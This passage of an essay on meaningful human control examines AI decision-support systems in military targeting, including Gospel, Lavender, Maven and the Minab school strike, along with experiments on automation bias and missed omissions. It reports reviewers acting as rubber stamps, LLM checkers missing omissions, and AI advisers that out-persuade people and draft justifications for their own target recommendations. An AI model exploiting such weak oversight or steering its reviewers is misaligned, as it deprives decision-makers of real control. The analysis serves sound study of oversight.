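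An operator who can veto strikes recommended by software has a real power, but its value depends on whether he can tell when to use it. Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong. If he rejects 20 at random, he stops, on average, two of the wrong ones and 18 of the right ones. Of the 80 strikes that go ahead, eight are wrong, which is still 10%. If he instead has the evidence and rejects nine of the ten wrong recommendations and nine of the 90 right ones, only one of the remaining 82 strikes is wrong. His legal power is the same in both cases, but his decisions track the reasons for and against a strike only in the second. Even a well-informed veto does not let him choose options that the software never showed him.

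### When nobody is responsible

If no one has enough control over what a machine does, it may be unfair to blame anyone for the harm. Matthias (2004) named this problem in *The responsibility gap*. Normally, he argues, a machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Machines that keep learning after they are sold do not fit this division. In one of his examples, a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no operator gave the lift an order.

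A human expert could check the machine's output and take responsibility for it, but Matthias argues that people often build such machines for places without experts. His example is software that diagnoses lung cancer in poor rural areas. If every clinic had a pathologist to check the diagnoses, nobody would need the software. This argument is less convincing where experts exist and an organisation buys the software to save their time.

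Sparrow applies the problem to war by imagining an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers may not be to blame, since they may have warned the army of this risk and could not predict everything a learning machine would choose. Blaming the commander would be unfair if the machine really chose its own targets, and punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer. Sparrow holds that a war can be just only if someone can justly be held responsible for the deaths in it, and concludes that using such weapons is unethical.

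He adds that a version of the problem remains when a human makes the final decision. A fighter pilot may decide whether to fire based on icons that software has marked as friend or foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot may not be to blame, and one must ask who was responsible for the information he acted on.

Schulzke replies in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that a military hierarchy already distributes responsibility, so responsibility can be settled within the chain of command. Other philosophers deny that machines create responsibility gaps at all. Much of the disagreement is about when a death for which nobody is to blame counts as an accident. Matthias accepts that if a remotely controlled vehicle falls into a hole during a sandstorm on Mars, nobody is responsible and society bears the cost. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war, but objects to weapons that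 typically leave no one to hold responsible.

His argument is strongest against the machines he had in mind, which form and revise their own goals. It is weaker against a munition that searches an area for the shape of a gun. A commander who launches such a weapon knowing that it is erratic has already done something wrong, whatever it hits. Her responsibility traces back to the launch, much as a drunk driver's traces back to the decision to drink. But she is responsible in this way only if she knew, or could have found out, how the weapon behaves.

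### When the wrong person takes the blame

Somebody usually gets the blame in practice, and Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that it is often the nearest human operator, who may have had little control. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In this analogy, the operator absorbs the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology.

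At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a valve stuck open and cooling water drained out of the reactor system. No control room instrument directly showed how much water was left. The operators thought there was too much and shut off the emergency pumps. News reports blamed human error, although managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the equipment where the accident began.

In March 2018 an Uber self-driving test car killed a woman wheeling her bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber's software had failed to recognise her as a pedestrian, and the car's built-in automatic braking was switched off while that software was driving. Within days the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault and would not rule out charges against the safety driver. Prosecutors later decided not to charge the company, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three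 years' probation. The driver deserved some of the blame because she had been looking away from the road. But people are bad at the job Uber had given her, watching a machine that nearly always works and taking over within seconds when it fails.

Elish discusses a handful of accidents, so her work cannot show how often this happens, and she studies public blame more than legal liability. In a counterexample she gives, the manufacturer took the blame after a radiation machine called the Therac-25 overdosed patients in the 1980s, partly because investigators had found the software error before the story became public.

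The pattern is a particular danger for reservations based on accountability, such as the one Engin and colleagues propose. A rule that requires a human signature always provides someone to blame, so formally there is never a responsibility gap. For decades, American aviation rules have made the pilot in command "directly responsible for" the aircraft and the final authority over it. Elish observes that control has since spread to software and its designers, while responsibility has largely stayed with the pilot.

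### Whose reasons count

The tracking condition requires only that the reasons a system follows be human, and these may belong to the operator, a designer or a legislature. An automated car, for instance, has to obey the speed limit even if its driver is in a hurry. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven acknowledge that people who accept the definition can therefore still disagree about whether a particular car is under control. The rule for a reserved domain names the person whose judgment matters, but it does not identify which of that person's reasons the system should follow.

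In 2020 Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, sorted these reasons by how close they are to the action, calling the immediate ones proximal and the remote ones distal. A driver may want the car to steer right so that she can leave the motorway, and want to leave the motorway to get home safely. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) points out that a system can track the proximal reasons perfectly and still fail to track the distal ones. For example, an AI agent told to shorten a hospital's waiting list might remove every patient who has not answered a letter.

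Veluwenkamp identifies a further ambiguity in "reasons", which can mean motives or good reasons. Someone who wrongly expects rain has a motive for carrying an umbrella, but no good reason to. Veluwenkamp argues that a system should track good reasons rather than motives, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory concerns whether people respond to good reasons. An addict lacks control even if his behaviour follows his cravings exactly.

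Requiring a system to track good reasons avoids approving one that faithfully carries out a mistake, but it creates a difficulty for reserved decisions. Suppose software correctly overrides a general's order because the facts are against it. The software has tracked the good reasons, but it has also taken the decision away from her. Reserving a decision for someone normally gives them the right to make it even when someone else would decide better. The general must therefore still be able to impose her own judgment, even if the system tracks good reasons.

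### A matter of degree

Tracking also comes in degrees. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that people must set a threshold for how reliably a system responds, and that a care robot should respond more readily to signs of distress than a robot in a shop. The need for a threshold resembles Scalia's problem with delegated policymaking, and it seems to bring back a line drawn by quantity.

A tracking threshold measures how well the whole arrangement responds to reasons, not the machine's share of the decisions. A law can still reserve the domain of target selection for humans and use the threshold to decide whether the person in charge really controls it. Responsiveness can be measured, unlike the amount of policy in a statute. A tester changes one fact in a test case and sees whether the outcome changes. But a system may pass 99% of tests in open country and far fewer in a village, so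 whoever chooses the tests largely decides whether it meets the threshold.

### Can anyone audit it?

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require a system's responsiveness to be demonstrable and verifiable. But tracking concerns what would have happened in other circumstances, which cannot be verified from a record of actual strikes. Tracing is also hard to audit, because a training certificate does not prove that an officer understood the training. Nor is it settled what kind of understanding tracing requires. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which applies both conditions to scientific research, holds that tracing fails if one cannot understand how a system's behaviour unfolds, a test that many large neural networks would fail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's wording is easier to meet, since it asks for an understanding of what the system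 can do and what effects it may have.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, tried to turn the two conditions into four properties that designers can work on. For each property, the table adds a check that an inspector could make and applies it to the officer with the list of targets.

| Property | Possible check | The officer |
|---|---|---|
| The system has an explicit domain of morally loaded situations in which it may operate | Compare the written limits with the log of what the software did | Passes if the army wrote such limits and the software kept to them |
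| People and software have compatible representations | Ask the user what a score means, and compare the answer with the real error rate | Fails, because he does not know the error rate |
| A person's responsibility matches their ability and authority to control the system | Compare what the person answers for with their information, time and powers | Fails, because he answers for strikes that he cannot assess |
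| Explicit links connect the software's actions to people who are aware of their moral responsibility | Follow one recommendation back to named people and interview them | Passes only in part, because the developers feel no responsibility |

Comparing responsibility with ability is the most useful of these checks for a reserved domain because it can reveal, before an accident, that an operator is in control in name only. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same principle to software that writes and changes programs. It advises companies to assign responsibility only where a person can intervene effectively, and suggests interview questions, such as asking staff when they believe human approval is required. It also notes that there is no strong evidence for the practice.

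Most of the testing so far concerns cars. *A Meaningful Human Control Perspective on User Perception* (2024) applied the framework to Tesla drivers, dividing their reasons into moral, strategic, tactical and operational. Wanting to change lanes smoothly, for example, is a tactical reason, and the car tracks it if the driver finds the lane change smooth. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines driving measurements with questionnaires to see how closely the measurements match drivers' sense of control. A driver can feel a bad lane change immediately and take the wheel. But the officer who approved the strike on the taxi driver may never learn that he made a mistake, so a questionnaire about his sense of control would not reveal it.

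## AI systems that choose what a commander sees

The officer who approved the strike on the taxi driver was using a decision-support system, which is software that analyses data and makes recommendations while a person formally decides. It was not a lethal autonomous weapon system (LAWS), because the strike needed the officer's approval. If the army had connected the same software directly to a missile, the combination would have been a LAWS, but the taxi driver would have died either way.

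### Recommending a target and striking it

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), divides targeting into four phases: setting the goals, finding and listing targets, carrying out the attacks, and assessing the results. An autonomous weapon works only in the attack phase, where it turns a general instruction, such as "radar stations in this valley", into particular strikes. Decision-support software can contribute to every phase, though using it to set the overall goals is still mostly an ambition. It can describe a situation by filtering and flagging information, predict what an enemy will do, or recommend targets and weapons.

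The systems also differ in how they cause harm. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a farmer for a soldier attacks him unless something stops it, while the same mistake by decision-support software harms him only if a person believes the result and acts on it. Safeguards for autonomous weapons therefore set limits before the launch or let someone switch the weapon off. For decision support, Blanchard and Bruun emphasise whether users can challenge, correct or ignore the output.

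The extra human step protects the farmer only if the person has another way to find out who he is. The Patriot air-defence system, one of SIPRI's examples, has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an automatic mode, in which it fires by itself. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot computer classified an approaching aircraft as a missile aimed at the battery's radar. The American crew, who got almost all their information about the aircraft from the system, decided to fire and killed the two airmen in a British Tornado jet that was returning to base.

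Because a single switch can turn decision support into an autonomous weapon, Blanchard and Bruun suggest that governments look at how people configure and use a system. They set out three options: cover decision support in the existing talks on autonomous weapons, start separate talks, or make no special provision. They think the evidence could justify any of these and that the choice depends on political will. The provision on AI-identified targets that the Geneva delegates deleted would have been a small step towards the first option.

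### Influence without a broken rule

Suppose an army reserves every decision to strike for a commander, and everyone follows that rule. Her software analyzes drone video, intercepted calls and written reports, and each morning it lists the five targets in her area that it ranks as most important. The list can largely determine which targets she considers before she decides whether to strike.

The software's omissions are the hardest influence for a commander to notice. An aid agency knows that families have moved into a warehouse, but the software does not read the agency's reports, so the target list describes the warehouse as an ordinary supply depot. An ammunition store that the commander would have put first is missing, because the ranking counts recent radio traffic and there has been little from the store. She can reject anything on the list, but nothing prompts her to ask about the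 families or the store.

A summary can mislead even if every statement in it is true. Three reports may mention soldiers at the warehouse, and the summary may accurately count "three reports of military use". If all three repeat one informant's story, the summary makes one source look like three. The commander would have to read the original reports to discover this, but the army bought the software so that she would not need to read them.

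The software may then list ways of attacking the warehouse: a rocket, a glide bomb or artillery. The list leaves out watching the building for another day or warning the people inside to leave. She is still free to refuse, as the official with the penalty notices was, but the list directs her attention to which weapon to use rather than whether to strike.

A commander can misread an accurate confidence figure. Suppose the software labels the warehouse "military, 92%" because in tests it recognised 92% of military warehouses and wrongly flagged 8% of civilian ones. The commander may think the warehouse is 92% likely to be military. But if the town has 10 military and 190 civilian warehouses, the software will flag about nine of the military ones and 15 of the civilian ones, so the chance that a flagged warehouse is military is below 40%. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence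 in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that people trust statistical inferences more than they should, and that the interface may not show how unreliable an inference is.

The speed of the software also affects how long she can think about each target. If it produces 200 targets in a ten-hour shift, she has three minutes for each, though nobody has ordered her to hurry. She could let the queue grow, but her superiors may ask why she is leaving so many targets untouched. The British army promoted its prototype targeting system ASGARD, which it tried out in Estonia in 2025, as a way to cut targeting time from hours or days to minutes. Under the laws of war, whether a precaution is feasible depends partly on the time available. Human Rights Watch argues that an army that chooses a fast method cannot then use lack of time as an excuse.

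Human intelligence officers have always omitted, summarised and ranked information for commanders. But a commander can ask an officer what he left out, and may notice him hesitate. Officers also make different mistakes, whereas a flaw in one program reaches every headquarters that uses it. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) quotes a similar warning from Steven Feldstein, a former US State Department official, who thinks design flaws can easily have large effects when machines do so much of the work of combining intelligence.

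### What the approval rate hides

Counting how often people accept such a system's recommendations can be a badly misleading way to check on it, as an invented example shows.

An army is watching 1,000 sites, and 50 of them are real threats, such as hidden rocket launchers. Software scores every site and flags those above a threshold. A reviewer who never makes a mistake examines each flagged site, approves the real threats and rejects the rest. Later somebody raises the threshold, so the software flags only sites with very high scores.

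| | Original threshold | Stricter threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Sites flagged | 60 | 32 |
| Real threats among them | 45 | 30 |
| Harmless sites among them | 15 | 2 |
| Share the reviewer approves | 75% | 94% |
| Real threats the reviewer never sees | 5 | 20 |

The army now misses four times as many launchers, although the reviewer has made no mistakes and the software is as good as before at telling launchers from farm buildings. The missed launchers don't affect the approval rate because the reviewer never got to approve or reject them. An inspector who saw only the approval rates might conclude that the software had improved or that the reviewer had become careless.

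The stricter threshold may still be better, because real reviewers make mistakes. If she wrongly approves a third of the harmless sites she is shown, the original threshold leads to five wrong strikes and the stricter one to fewer than one. The stricter threshold is much safer for people who live near the harmless sites, but more dangerous for soldiers within range of the 15 extra launchers that go undetected. Someone has to decide how many undetected launchers to accept to avoid one wrong strike. That decision is as serious as most of the strikes, but a rule that reserves each strike for a commander does not cover it, and an engineer at the software company might make it by adjusting a setting.

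The army could find the missing threats by having someone examine a random sample of the sites the software did not flag. On average, 100 such sites would contain about two launchers under the stricter threshold, and 200 would contain about one under the original. The examiner would need information other than the software's scores, which had already ranked these sites as harmless. Examining 100 extra sites would also take time, since that is about three times the number the stricter threshold sends to the reviewer. Planting flawed recommendations among the real ones, as Pistillo and colleagues suggest, would test the reviewer but not reveal what the software had left out.

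### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known systems of this kind are Israeli. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets. Lavender, according to journalists, marks individuals as suspected members of armed groups.

The Israeli military has confirmed that it uses Gospel. In November 2023, a few weeks into the war in Gaza, it wrote on its website that the system helped it produce targets quickly, and that an analyst compares the system's recommendation with their own identification. Aviv Kochavi, who headed the military until January 2023, told an interviewer later that year that its staff used to produce 50 targets in Gaza in a year, and that an AI system had produced 100 in a day. He said the military had attacked about half of those 100. As with the 1,000 sites, that proportion is weak evidence of how well anybody checked the targets.

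The claims about Lavender come mainly from an April 2024 article in *+972 Magazine*, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, which relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each name before a strike, often confirming only that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. According to Human Rights Watch, one officer felt he added nothing beyond a rubber stamp.

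The military denied this, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently check whether each target is lawful. In both accounts, software supplies information about suspects to an analyst. The accounts differ on whether the software also nominated people and how much checking the analysts did. The broad agreement of six anonymous witnesses is significant evidence, but outsiders cannot test it. The military could probably settle how long analysts spent on each target by publishing how long each file stayed open before approval.

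If the reported figures are right, one officer spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names would need about 206 hours, or five weeks of work. At half an hour each, the review would take about nine years. Most of the time saved would therefore have come from shortening the human review. Checking that the target was male could catch one type of error, such as a phone that had passed to a woman, but it could not show whether a man belonged to an armed group. At a 10% error rate, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly listed.

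Another reported Israeli system, called "Where's Daddy?", influences when and where a strike takes place. According to Blanchard and Bruun, it reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a target they have already chosen arrives at a particular place. *+972* reported that this place was often the family home. The operator still decides whether to strike, but an alert sent when a man gets home makes an attack easiest when his family is most likely to be with him.

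### Maven and the war with Iran

The US Defense Department started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video with software. The data company Palantir supplies its successor, the Maven Smart System, under a $1.3 billion contract. According to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026), the system combines satellite images, drone video, radar and intercepted signals, classifies targets, recommends weapons and prepares strike plans. An official of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg in 2024 that Maven had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria that February. She said people checked what it found, and that in trials the attack plans and weapons it suggested had often been worse than those of human planners.

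American officials have been fairly open about using AI in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, said in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sift through large amounts of data in seconds. At a Palantir conference the next day, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, described how Maven draws a common picture of the battlefield, picks the unit best placed to strike each target, and proposes the direction of attack and the munitions, according to Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. The software's role in the war therefore goes beyond finding targets.

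Claude's role is less certain. *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?* (Olson, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that, hours after President Trump told agencies to stop using Claude, Central Command used it for intelligence assessments, identifying targets and simulating battles. Military Times reports that, within Maven, Claude ranks targets by importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. If so, the same system gives the reviewer both the target and the argument for attacking it, much as Henry Wallace received his findings from the officials who had argued the government's case.

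US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, an average of at least one every 86 seconds. Reviews could take longer than that because many people were reviewing targets at once and staff had examined some of them long before the war. But at that pace, senior officers could look closely at only a few targets.

### The school in Minab

On that first day, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Counts differ, and a letter from members of Congress published by the Office of Rep. Crow (2026) gives 175. The school had its own website. It stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard and had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

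The Pentagon opened an inquiry in March and had not published its findings by 26 November, according to O'Connor. In May, Cooper said that the preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces. Most other public information about the inquiry comes from unnamed officials, whose emphasis changed over time.

In March, sources told the *Washington Post* that the cause was probably an intelligence error (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Officials called AI an "unlikely" cause in a *New York Times* report relayed by Gizmodo. The *Los Angeles Times* later explained how the error went uncorrected, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. An analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in an intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. Other staff reviewed the site several times, but nobody updated the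 database. Target vetting, a fuller check of the intelligence behind a target, is optional, and it is unclear whether anyone asked for it.

By September the account of the Minab school strike included AI. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* summarises a Bloomberg investigation in which officials familiar with the inquiry described preventable lapses. The Defense Department had cut the teams that study how to avoid harming civilians, and nobody from those teams had examined the site. Maven had helped cut the time spent on target lists from hours to minutes. Some Central Command staff had expected it to detect old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

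The accounts from March and September can both be right. People had failed to correct a database years earlier, and staff in 2026 were less likely to catch the mistake because they thought the software would. If the reports are accurate, Maven contributed to the strike mainly by giving no warning, which staff took as a sign that the record was sound. Palantir says that checking the record was never its job. A rule against delegation would not have prevented this, because nobody had delegated anything to the software and staff had only assumed that it was checking.

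Congress may have trouble getting the findings. The House's draft defence bill would require the Pentagon to hand over the final report within 30 days of completing it, but the deadline would not start until the department declared the report finished. In October, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* in The Straits Times reported that the inquiry had been nearly complete for months while a Pentagon official still described it as ongoing.

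In September a UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the finding is not binding. The White House dismissed it.

### The defence of such systems

Armed forces and software companies defend decision support mainly by arguing that it gives commanders more information, prevents errors, and leaves people more time to think.

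The claim about information has the most support. No staff can watch all the video that drones record, and the Minab strike supports the case for better software. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that, according to former officials, AI would probably not have made this mistake, since a closer comparison of satellite images or a simple internet search would have revealed the school. People made much the same mistake in 1999, long before such software existed, when American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Planners had used old maps to locate a Yugoslav arms agency, and the databases meant to prevent such errors did not contain the embassy's new address. After Minab, Palantir gave Maven a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies.

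Evidence that such systems reduce errors is weaker, and some of it suggests the opposite. Pentagon figures published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times show Maven identifying objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Newer versions may do better. Recognising a truck is also only part of the job, since the truck may be civilian. Albergotti's sources were describing what AI would have done in a single case, after the correct answer was known. To measure errors across a campaign, an army would have to investigate its strikes afterwards and publish the results for those made with and without the software.

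When software saves staff time, an army can use that time to check targets more carefully or to strike more of them. A staff with 500 hours that needs five hours to prepare each target can prepare 100. If software cuts preparation to one hour per target, the staff can prepare the same 100 and spend the other 400 hours checking them, or it can prepare 500 and check them no more than before. The American campaign looks much more like the second choice. According to O'Connor, US and Israeli forces had struck 13,000 targets after a month, and Feldstein describes the time operators have to review the intelligence as exceedingly small. By July, according to an Axios report that O'Connor cites, Cooper had told the White House that the target list was mostly exhausted.

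Guyot and Moyes (2026), in *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, think the same pattern of more attacks and little human evaluation has held generally. Writing for Article 36, they want states to stop using AI as a basis for recommending targets until there are international rules. Human Rights Watch also wants a moratorium until states meet several conditions, including that a system's speed and scale stay within what its users can mentally handle. This condition is more useful than a general demand for human control, because an inspector could count the targets each reviewer handles in a day.

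A complete halt would also have a drawback, because it would leave armies with their older databases, and in the mid-2010s some American target data on Syria was 10 to 20 years old. A narrower rule might let software flag doubtful targets but not propose new ones, since a mistaken proposal can kill a family, while a mistaken flag takes up an hour of an analyst's time. But reviewers could come to rely on the absence of a flag, as staff at Central Command reportedly did, so the software would have to show which records it had checked and how old they were.

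Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, cares less about whether a person or a machine makes the decision than about whether anyone checks the result afterwards. He told Newsweek that militaries rarely ask for AI features that would prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

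## Experiments on human judgment with AI advice

Armies rarely publish how often their staff accept a wrong recommendation. Psychologists can measure how often people do this in experiments, because they control the advice and know the right answer. People who have the final say can follow wrong advice, reject right advice, or fail to notice what the advice left out. Automation bias includes both following wrong advice and missing a problem because the machine raised no alert. Under the EU's AI Act, human overseers are expected to be aware of this bias. Researchers call the rejection of good machine advice "algorithm aversion".

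### Following wrong advice

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people learn to distrust a bad adviser. In one of their four experiments, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability. Each student then got AI advice on five of the questions, either as a one-line hint or in a conversation with GPT-4.5, which the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. The advice on the first four questions was always right for some students and always wrong for others. On the fifth, it was wrong for everyone, and the students had already answered that question correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. Only some students were told the right answer after each question. The table shows how many switched to the wrong answer on the fifth question.

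| | Adviser right on the first four | Adviser wrong on the first four |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, student learned the answers | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, student did not | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, student learned the answers | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, student did not | 19% | 16% |

Students who learned the answers became wary of the bad adviser. Those who did not learn them trusted it about as much as the good one, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. A good record also had a downside, because two-thirds of the students whose adviser had earned their trust in conversation gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of.

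Reserved decisions often provide little feedback of this kind. A parole board may hear that a prisoner it released has reoffended, but it never learns whether a prisoner it kept in prison would have done so.

Experience reduces the harm from wrong AI advice but does not eliminate it. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues (2023), reviewed in *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions cut the share of mammograms rated correctly from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, in which wrong AI advice left people less accurate than they were without AI.

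*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on future officers. The study compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, randomly right or wrong, from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

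In the easier rounds, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials, compared with 9.0% for the public. The trials counted here include those in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues' statistical model gives estimates of this rate of 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Horowitz and Kahn had earlier run the same experiment on 9,000 adults in those nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to it, people with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. But only 25 participants answered both factual questions about AI correctly, so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

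People may follow a machine's bad advice without trusting machines more than humans. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) ran three Dutch experiments with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants judged fictional teachers with the help of a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. In all three experiments, they followed the algorithm no more than the expert.

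In the second experiment, participants followed advice more readily when it matched ethnic stereotypes, a pattern Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence. The civil servants did not do this. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the civil servants were careful because of a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, partly on the basis of an algorithm.

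The source of the advice seems to matter more when the adviser can argue. Cadets changed their answers about as often for an AI system as for a human analyst when each gave only a verdict. In Jones and colleagues' last experiment, where participants conversed with the adviser, 83% followed the AI and 65% followed a human.

People are also less likely to correct a wrong AI suggestion when doing so takes extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment that found this among 2,784 people working on a labelling task. An official who must rewrite a page of reasons whenever she changes a fine has the same incentive to let the draft stand.

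### Rejecting right advice

People can also die when operators distrust a machine's correct advice. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification.

Kahn and colleagues probably greatly overstate how often people reject right advice. They report that both groups in their experiment did so in about 45% of trials, which would make this failure far more common than following wrong advice. They say they counted only trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But 702 people did five easy rounds each, with AI advice in about 45% of them, which makes about 1,580 trials with advice in total, and the analysis covers 1,592. It therefore seems to include trials in which the AI agreed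 with an answer that was already right, and keeping that answer is not rejecting advice. The figures for following wrong advice do not have this problem, because people can switch only to an answer they have not already given.

A trial with 50 American doctors, published in 2024, offers better evidence. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning when they could use a language model alongside their usual resources, and 74% with the usual resources alone. The model by itself scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the assisted doctors missed most of the improvement it could have given them. Some may have rejected its suggestions, and others may have asked it the wrong questions.

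Vaccaro and colleagues, in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), pooled the results of 106 experiments to test whether people with AI did better than people alone, and whether they did better than either people or AI alone, whichever was better. For example, if a doctor is right 70% of the time, a program 85%, and the two together 80%, the pair does better than the doctor alone but worse than the program alone.

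On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The combination tended to outperform both when the person was better alone, and to do worse than the AI when the AI was better alone.

An official who is less accurate than her software will therefore tend to make its decisions worse when she overrides it. Reserving decisions for humans on grounds of accountability means accepting those worse decisions. But an official who sets fines less accurately than the software on average may still know something important about a particular case, such as that the factory reported its own leak, that the software doesn't.

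### Failing to notice what is missing

Researchers know least about omissions. Kahn and colleagues could not test for them, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving a recommendation. An older aviation study, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), tested something similar by having students monitor instruments in a simulated flight. Students without a computer aid responded to 97% of the events that mattered. Students with a usually reliable aid responded to only 59% of the events that it failed to announce, although the instruments still showed them.

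An official who reads a summary has no such instruments. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out that in legal drafting, a lawyer can find a missing precedent only by redoing the research.

The closest evidence on professionals comes from medicine. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions researchers had planted.

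Using a second AI system as a checker may not solve the problem. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tested AI checkers by having them compare clinical notes with transcripts of the consultations. One checker could tell a note with a false statement from a correct one 89% of the time. It could tell a note with an omission from a complete one only about 56% of the time, which is close to chance, even when instructed to look for omissions. Checkers did better if they first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note. The best of these caught only 37% of the notes with an omission and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

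It is still unclear how much harm omissions do to decisions. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studied AI assistants that leave out critical information because they have stored a user's preferences. In one condition, the share of harmful plans rose from 20% to 23%, and in the others the change could have been due to chance. But the reader was another AI model, which could fill gaps from its own knowledge in a way that a caseworker who has never heard of an exemption cannot.

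In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 participants saw mock search results on disputed topics, some with an AI summary that stressed benefits or harms. Participants who saw a summary moved towards its position, including in the policies they supported.

Distrusting AI summaries may not protect people from their influence. Participants in *First Impressions* (2026) said they trusted user reviews more than AI summaries of them, but the summaries influenced them more than the reviews did about twice as often as they recognised. None of this research tested officials who decide cases from summaries, so the evidence on omissions doesn't show how often they would decide wrongly.

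### AI advisers that persuade

An adviser can also change a decision by arguing for one side. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, first published June 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people that compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. The people they tried to persuade were online volunteers.

In the first experiment, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader, and rated it again. Fifty-six elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted opinions by 8.3 points more than a chat about an unrelated topic did. AI systems shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The debaters then had about eight hours of coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but they still shifted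 opinions by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

In the last experiment, participants could give away part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation to Save the Children by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

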